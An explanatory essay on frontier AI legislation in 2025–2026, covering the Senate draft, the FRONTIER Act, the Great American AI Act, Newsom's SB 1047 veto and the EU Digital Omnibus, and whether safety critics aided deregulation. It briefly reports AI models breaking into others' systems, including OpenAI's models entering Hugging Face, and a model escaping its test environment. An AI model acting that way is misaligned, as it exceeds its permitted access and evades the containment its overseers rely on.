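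A court would read Larkspur's documents to decide what the company knew and which precautions it considered. The most important one might be an email in which a tester warns that the filter fails in Portuguese, or the minutes of the meeting where an executive decided to release the model anyway. A company that never ran the test would have no such email, so its lawyers could say it didn't know of the danger. The victims would then have to show that it should have looked.

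A duty of care therefore works better alongside a duty to test and keep records. Otherwise, a cautious lawyer might advise Larkspur to write down as little as possible. But courts have to assess whether a company's safety plan was any good. If judges treat a long plan as proof of care, as some did with employers' harassment policies, the records can protect a careless company.

Developers can fairly complain that a duty to take "reasonable" care doesn't tell them what specific steps to take. An agency can publish guidance, but companies will want assurance that following it satisfies the duty. If the agency gives that assurance, the guidance becomes the checklist that the duty of care was supposed to replace.

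### The Senate draft of September 2026

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would have combined a duty of care with government power to stop a model's release. They were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. The details come from unnamed aides and lobbyists. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had published no text.

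*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a draft that would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could have challenged that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state laws on some of the same risks.

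A later Reuters story, carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary could have requested proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could have sent government auditors to test the developer's products. Unlike in an ordinary negligence case, the government wouldn't have had to wait for an injury. But Reuters couldn't find out what would count as "reasonable", and a developer asked for proof would presumably have answered with documents and test results.

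The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The choice matters because a developer that runs its own test can choose easy questions or stop testing once it gets a good result.

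Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told them that the committee could take up a bill only after the November election. President Trump had suggested that existing law was enough. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, not including this draft.

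### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a text, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees that day.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the template of SB 53 and the yearly compliance audit of the Illinois law. It adds a standard for results, which requires a developer's precautions to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both.

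This standard would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions meet the standard. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and a new Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad report. The verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out.

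The bill's benefit test could excuse a popular model from cheap precautions, because it compares the whole model's benefits with its remaining risk. Suppose Larkspur's model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and an expected catastrophic loss of $100 million. The benefits are a hundred times larger, so the model passes without the $50 million safeguard. Under Hand's formula, which compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent, Larkspur would be careless to leave the safeguard out. The Commerce official could perhaps correct this in the regulations.

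The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding of danger. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

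If the tests are inconclusive, the outcome could depend on who bears that burden. The model stays on sale if the secretary must show that it is dangerous, but stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer by requiring approval before a release.

Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it doesn't preempt stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, hasn't formally joined it, though the two are still talking.

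| Proposal | What a developer must achieve | Who judges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe | Commerce secretary, with a challenge in federal court | Talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers; commerce secretary in emergencies | In House committees; Trahan has published a revision |
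| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies; commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Introduced in the Senate |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

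### How much procedure would remain

Rules about results could replace some procedural rules where harm is frequent, traceable and small enough for developers to pay for. If developers had to pay for every break-in by their models, a legislature could let them decide how to contain the models. The legislature would still have to require developers to report break-ins, since a victim may not know whose model got in. Lehane has proposed requiring companies to promptly notify anyone whose systems their models have entered without permission.

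A performance test could also shorten the paperwork. Larkspur wouldn't need ten pages on its cybersecurity if government hackers regularly tried to steal its weights and published whether they succeeded. The hackers would need to record what they attacked and for how long, because otherwise nobody could tell whether they failed because the security was strong or because they hadn't tried hard enough.

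A court can judge a catastrophe only after the harm is done, and the absence of one proves almost nothing. Anyone judging a developer before then must rely on tests, and on evidence of how the company runs them and responds to bad results. The company will write much of that evidence. The stronger federal proposals would let someone else check it and give that person the power to stop a release.

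## Whether the shared complaint has helped deregulation

When a safety researcher warns that a law will produce "toothless frameworks", a lobbyist who wants no law at all can cite the warning. Safety advocates' criticism of process mandates may therefore have made it easier for others to block, weaken or delay them.

The claim goes further than saying that opponents of regulation use the box-ticking critique. Chamber of Progress used it against SB 53, but a trade group can think of that argument without help. Suppose a city council scraps the hygiene logs that restaurants must keep. The restaurant owners' association had called the logs useless. So had a food scientist, who wanted inspectors to swab the counters as well. Anyone who blames the scientist for the council's decision has to show three things:

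1. The council relied on the complaint that the logs were useless, and not only on some other reason, such as their cost.
2. The council took the complaint at least partly from the scientist, directly or through the association.
3. The council would probably have kept the logs if the scientist had said nothing.

Any claim about how the vote would have gone if the scientist had stayed silent is partly a guess. A lobbyist can also repeat her argument in a private meeting without naming her, so a missing citation doesn't settle where the complaint came from. California's audit clause, for example, was removed from SB 53 during negotiations that left no public record of who wanted it gone.

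Lobbyists have a good reason to name a food scientist who criticizes a restaurant rule. Restaurant owners sound self-interested when they complain about the rule themselves, and they are far more persuasive when they can say that food scientists agree. If safety advocates had been much help to the opponents of AI rules, some of those opponents should have quoted them in public, but such direct quotations are scarce. The trade groups' published objections to SB 53 and SB 315 rested mainly on cost, unclear standards and a lack of auditors, which they could argue without anyone's help.

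### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he was complaining about which models the bill covered (Newsom 2024). It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, and he thought that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The veto seems to fit the claim because he warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", and critics also complain that paperwork gives false reassurance. But his concern would apply however good the checks on large models were, because people might assume that smaller models had been checked too.

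He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and he did not call safety plans useless anywhere in the message. This position is closer to the safety advocates' than to Chamber of Progress's.

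Newsom named no safety critic in his veto message, and the bill's sponsors included safety groups that wanted him to sign it. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement released by the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, answered the message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi. He pointed out that the safeguards the bill demanded mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. He still lamented the veto, so he evidently thought a duty to write a plan and follow it was worth having.

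The veto also had more obvious causes. Silicon Valley opposed the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Earlier that month, Newsom had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, and he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He would very probably have vetoed the bill even if safety advocates had never complained about paperwork.

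An earlier episode in SB 1047's history supports the causal claim better than the veto does. In July 2024, Anthropic asked the legislature to prescribe fewer precautions in advance and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (Yew and Judge, 2025, *Anti-Regulatory AI*). In August, Senator Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general seek penalties for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or an imminent danger.

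Here a legislator did act on a complaint about prescriptive rules, and it came partly from people at Anthropic who had warned for years about catastrophic risk. But the bill would have regulated Anthropic, so the company had its own interest in the changes. Other developers wanted the same changes or larger ones, and Wiener might have made them without Anthropic's request. Anthropic also wanted to keep the duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan. After the amendments, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

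Yew and Judge's broader argument, that AI companies use safety research to steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards, is the closest thing to scholarly support for the causal claim. A company that runs its own tests can present itself as the expert on testing, and then say that the science is too young for binding rules. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, when it asked governments to help develop "nascent" methods for assessing risk. Yew and Judge claim only that companies can also use the tests to argue against binding rules, not that the tests are worthless.

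Their examples concern companies that cite the immaturity of their own field, which is a reason to wait. A campaigner who complains that SB 53 has no auditors is making a different complaint, one that supports hiring somebody to check the companies' plans.

The fight over SB 1047 affected the laws that followed. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, three state bills in 2025, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, left out some of its most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers, and lawmakers' new focus on transparency was partly a response to that dispute. Industry opposition to a stronger bill therefore helped produce laws that mostly require documents, and several of the same trade groups then complained about this. Both steps can be explained without any contribution from safety advocates.

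### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

A moratorium like this differs from preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, explains that preemption replaces state laws with federal ones, while a moratorium temporarily suspends the states' authority without requiring Congress to put anything in its place. For example, if the national government preempted a city's restaurant rules, national inspectors might replace the city's, but under a moratorium the city's inspectors would stop work and perhaps nobody would replace them.

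Complaints about safety paperwork probably had little to do with the moratorium. When the House voted on it, none of the three frontier safety laws existed. Newsom signed SB 53 four months later. The moratorium would also have covered laws on subjects such as fake pornographic images and automated hiring, where nobody was arguing about safety frameworks. Its supporters talked mostly about the burden of fifty different sets of rules and about staying ahead of China.

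Safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, campaigned against the ban. So did Amodei, who called it too blunt in June 2025 and asked Congress for a national transparency standard. He defended this process mandate as the alternative to having no rules.

Because the ban failed, there was also no deregulation to explain. Supporters tried and failed that autumn to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

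By then safety advocates had criticized SB 53 in writing. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a paper on the law's gaps in November 2025, a few weeks before the order. The group argued that SB 53 was too weak to be the national standard and that states should stay free to do more. The White House could have quoted the paper's criticisms and left out its conclusion, but it gave other reasons for the order. It said that the states' laws were a patchwork that made compliance harder, especially for startups, that the United States was in a race with its adversaries, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models.

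The administration's later National AI Policy Framework took the same approach. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's summary, describes the framework as favoring light rules and less fragmentation among the states, while leaving room for state laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The framework aimed in part to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. This is a complaint about burden rather than effectiveness, since a cumbersome rule can still make people safer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from another Washington think tank, says the federal government opposes state frontier laws because it is concerned about overregulation.

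### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The European Union has gone further than the United States in cutting back AI rules it had already passed. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 27, 2026. It postponed the act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties cover AI in sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and are separate from the act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

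Many of the rules are process mandates. A company must run a risk-management system, write technical documentation, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. If complaints about box-ticking had helped deregulation anywhere, this would be a likely place.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) quotes the European Commission's promise of "simpler, innovation-friendly rules". Ståhl and Romani, who represent the European Trade Union Confederation, are mainly concerned about a part of the amendment that removed machinery entirely from the act's high-risk rules. The official reason was to avoid duplication, because another EU law already regulates machine safety. That law has no equivalent requirements for AI, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

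Lawmakers who want to remove duplicate paperwork share part of the box-ticking critique, since they believe the second set of documents adds nothing. Sections of the machinery industry had lobbied hard for simpler compliance, within a wider campaign to make European business more competitive. The lawmakers didn't get the idea from people who wanted stricter rules.

The unions rejected the premise. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift with an AI system that is supposed to brake before a collision, and write that safety requirements for such systems are "not an administrative burden". In their example, a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognize a person, and the driver stops the truck himself with a few meters to spare. Without a record of what the system detected, neither he nor the union's safety representative can find out whether the fault lay in the sensors,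 the training data or the model.

They also argued that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. Manufacturers can follow the act's technical standards in the meantime, but a standard only explains how to meet a legal duty, and that duty no longer applies to machinery. Other European groups opposed the package for similar reasons. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society organizations and unions called on the Commission to drop its plans to loosen the EU's digital laws.

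There is a reasonable case for some delay. The technical standards for the high-risk duties were late, and a company that has to comply before the standard exists may produce the kind of empty document that critics complain about. NetChoice made the same point about auditors in Illinois. But this argument came from officials and industry, while the advocates in Europe were defending the procedures. The EU's decision therefore doesn't support the idea that safety critics' complaints caused it.

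### The Great American AI Act

The complaint had its most complicated effect on the Great American AI Act, a proposal that accepted much of the criticism. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

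In return, it would have required more than paperwork from developers with over $500 million in revenue. They would have had to publish and follow safety frameworks, submit to outside audits, and each hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which amounts to an adequacy review. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that it would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal agency in charge, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from the current $15 million. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the US attorney general.

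Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the text didn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Press accounts disagreed about the effect. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft wouldn't override the Illinois law, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' list. The draft would not have affected state laws on the use of AI or ordinary lawsuits over defective products.

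The sponsors praised the states' transparency and audit requirements and proposed to apply them nationally. They complained about paperwork for only one law on their list, a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objected that this requirement applied to startups as well as to the largest companies.

Safety advocates may still have helped preemption indirectly. They had asked for years for audits, as something better than paperwork, and a sponsor could now offer audits in exchange for a block on state laws. A Democrat who would never have supported a moratorium alone might support this bargain. But the technology industry and Trump's officials had wanted preemption long before anyone offered audits for it, so the demand for audits probably changed what supporters of preemption offered in return rather than their goal.

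Most safety advocates still rejected the bargain. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum into a national maximum. His group paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the outside verifiers but wrote that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal system for frontier AI, but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

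J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a version of the box-ticking critique when he told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper". He wanted the government to hire enforcement staff, which would have made the bill stricter. NetChoice objected to the same provisions, saying that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose companies' trade secrets, a concern that would have led a sponsor to cut the audits instead.

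The Institute for Security and Technology had warned of a further problem, timing, in June, when it commented on a separate federal proposal. A law can displace state rules on the day it takes effect, but test methods and trained assessors take years to develop. Suppose preemption began in January 2028 and the first licensed verifier started work in January 2029. Illinois would be unable to require audits for a year before the federal system could provide any. Industry groups cited the shortage of auditors as a reason not to require audits, but in this case it is also a reason to keep the states' laws in place until the replacements work.

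### What the sponsors changed

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and then introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with narrower preemption and tighter audit provisions. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, the sponsors took the group's criticism seriously and rewrote the bill, and Public Knowledge then supported it.

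Some of the critics backed the sponsor's claim that she had listened to them, a claim she had an obvious interest in making. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* quotes Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, who credited the sponsors with taking feedback seriously and called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, also thanked researchers and civil society groups for improving the bill.

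The revision was stricter only in some respects. It left alone state laws on subjects such as child safety and privacy, but the clause blocking state laws still targeted the three frontier safety laws, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary gives no expiry date for the block, which would have ended after three years under the June draft. The duty to hire a licensed verifier now applied only to the very largest developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers had no way to report a violation.

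In November, House members published two proposals that would let states keep stronger laws. Trahan's office released a summary of her own revision of the FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

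| Proposal | What would happen to state frontier safety laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Federal rules would replace them, with preemption lasting three years | Draft; its frontier AI provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | States could impose no new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | In House committees |
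| FRONTIER Act, November revision | States could keep stronger laws | Published by Trahan; Obernolte hasn't formally joined |
| SAFE AI Act, November | States could keep or pass stronger laws | Outline published November 19 |

Within a few months, members of both parties moved from blocking state laws to proposals that would preserve them. Safety advocates loudly criticized federal bills throughout this period. If such criticism helped deregulation, one would expect lawmakers to have moved in the opposite direction.

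The critics may not deserve all the credit. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, cited a model's escape from its test environment as a reason for the bill. The critics also objected mainly to preemption, not to box-ticking. Among lawmakers, Jacobs made the box-ticking critique most clearly. She complained that "the companies write their own rules," said that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise, and concluded that the government should have civil penalties and emergency powers.

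### Other explanations

The push against AI rules has several other explanations that don't involve safety advocates. The best documented is the desire to avoid conflicting state laws, which officials and sponsors repeatedly gave as their reason. This explains preemption well, since a developer that must file a different incident report in each of three states has a real complaint, even if all three reports are useful. It doesn't explain Newsom's veto, which concerned a single state's bill.

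Cost and the fear of falling behind foreign competitors explain the European case better than the box-ticking complaint does. In Washington, the competitor was usually China. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors cited competition as a reason for uniform rules but still wanted audits, so concern about China doesn't always lead to fewer regulatory duties.

Officials can give respectable reasons for decisions they made to please donors. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored strict AI laws. Newsom's veto and the Senate's vote on the moratorium came earlier, so this money can't have influenced either, though ordinary lobbying might help explain the veto. The money could have affected Congress in 2026, but Congress had passed no preemption law by early December, and the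 November proposals went in the opposite direction.

The House voted for a moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, before any state had a frontier safety law for safety advocates to criticize. Opponents of state rules evidently wanted to block them even without the advocates' complaint that SB 53 was too weak.

These cases can't rule out a small effect. If safety advocates' criticism raised a governor's chance of weakening a bill from 60 to 63 percent, nobody could detect the difference in a handful of decisions. Stronger evidence would include an email in which a lobbyist forwarded a safety researcher's essay to the governor's office, or a former aide's account of what changed the governor's mind. Some of this may exist in private. The public record supports the causal claim only weakly, mostly through Anthropic's part in the amendments to SB 1047.

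### When the same criticism can help either side

Criticism of a weak rule can lead to a stronger rule or to none, depending partly on what else lawmakers can vote for. Suppose a city council has nine members. Three want no hygiene rules for restaurants, four want to require a temperature log, and two will vote only for a rule they think works. A food scientist persuades these two that the log does little by itself.

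If the council can only accept or reject the log, the log gets four votes and fails. If someone has also proposed a log with yearly inspections, and the original log's four supporters would accept inspections too, the stronger rule gets six votes and passes. The scientist makes the same argument in both cases, but in the first she helps the members who want no rules.

Illinois resembled the council with the second proposal. Its legislators had a bill that added audits to the SB 53 template, so anyone who complained that nobody checked the frameworks could vote to have them checked. They passed it almost unanimously, though this doesn't prove that the complaint won any votes.

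By September 2025, California legislators had already removed the audits from SB 53. A campaigner who convinced Governor Newsom that the remaining bill was useless might have led him to veto it. Safety groups mostly acted as though they understood this risk. Encode sponsored the bill, a large coalition supported it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation published its list of the law's gaps after Newsom had signed it.

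A stronger proposal helps only if its sponsors can pass it. They may offer one just to divide the weaker bill's supporters. In the council example, two of the four members who wanted a log might have found inspections too expensive, and the stronger rule would then have got four votes and failed too. A critic also has more influence if she says which changes would win her support. Public Knowledge told the sponsors of the June draft that it opposed the draft but would work with them, which gave them a reason to rewrite the clause it disliked.

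Safety advocates could also attack the draft Great American AI Act with much less risk of ending up with no safety law than in opposing SB 53. If the federal bill failed, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would stay in force, subject to any challenge from the Justice Department. A veto of SB 53 by Newsom would have left California with no frontier safety law.

The November proposals change that calculation because they would set a national minimum while leaving the three existing state laws in place. Helping to defeat one of the proposals as too weak would therefore not protect any state law, and it would leave developers in other states without a federal minimum. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again, and critics will have another chance to ask for more.
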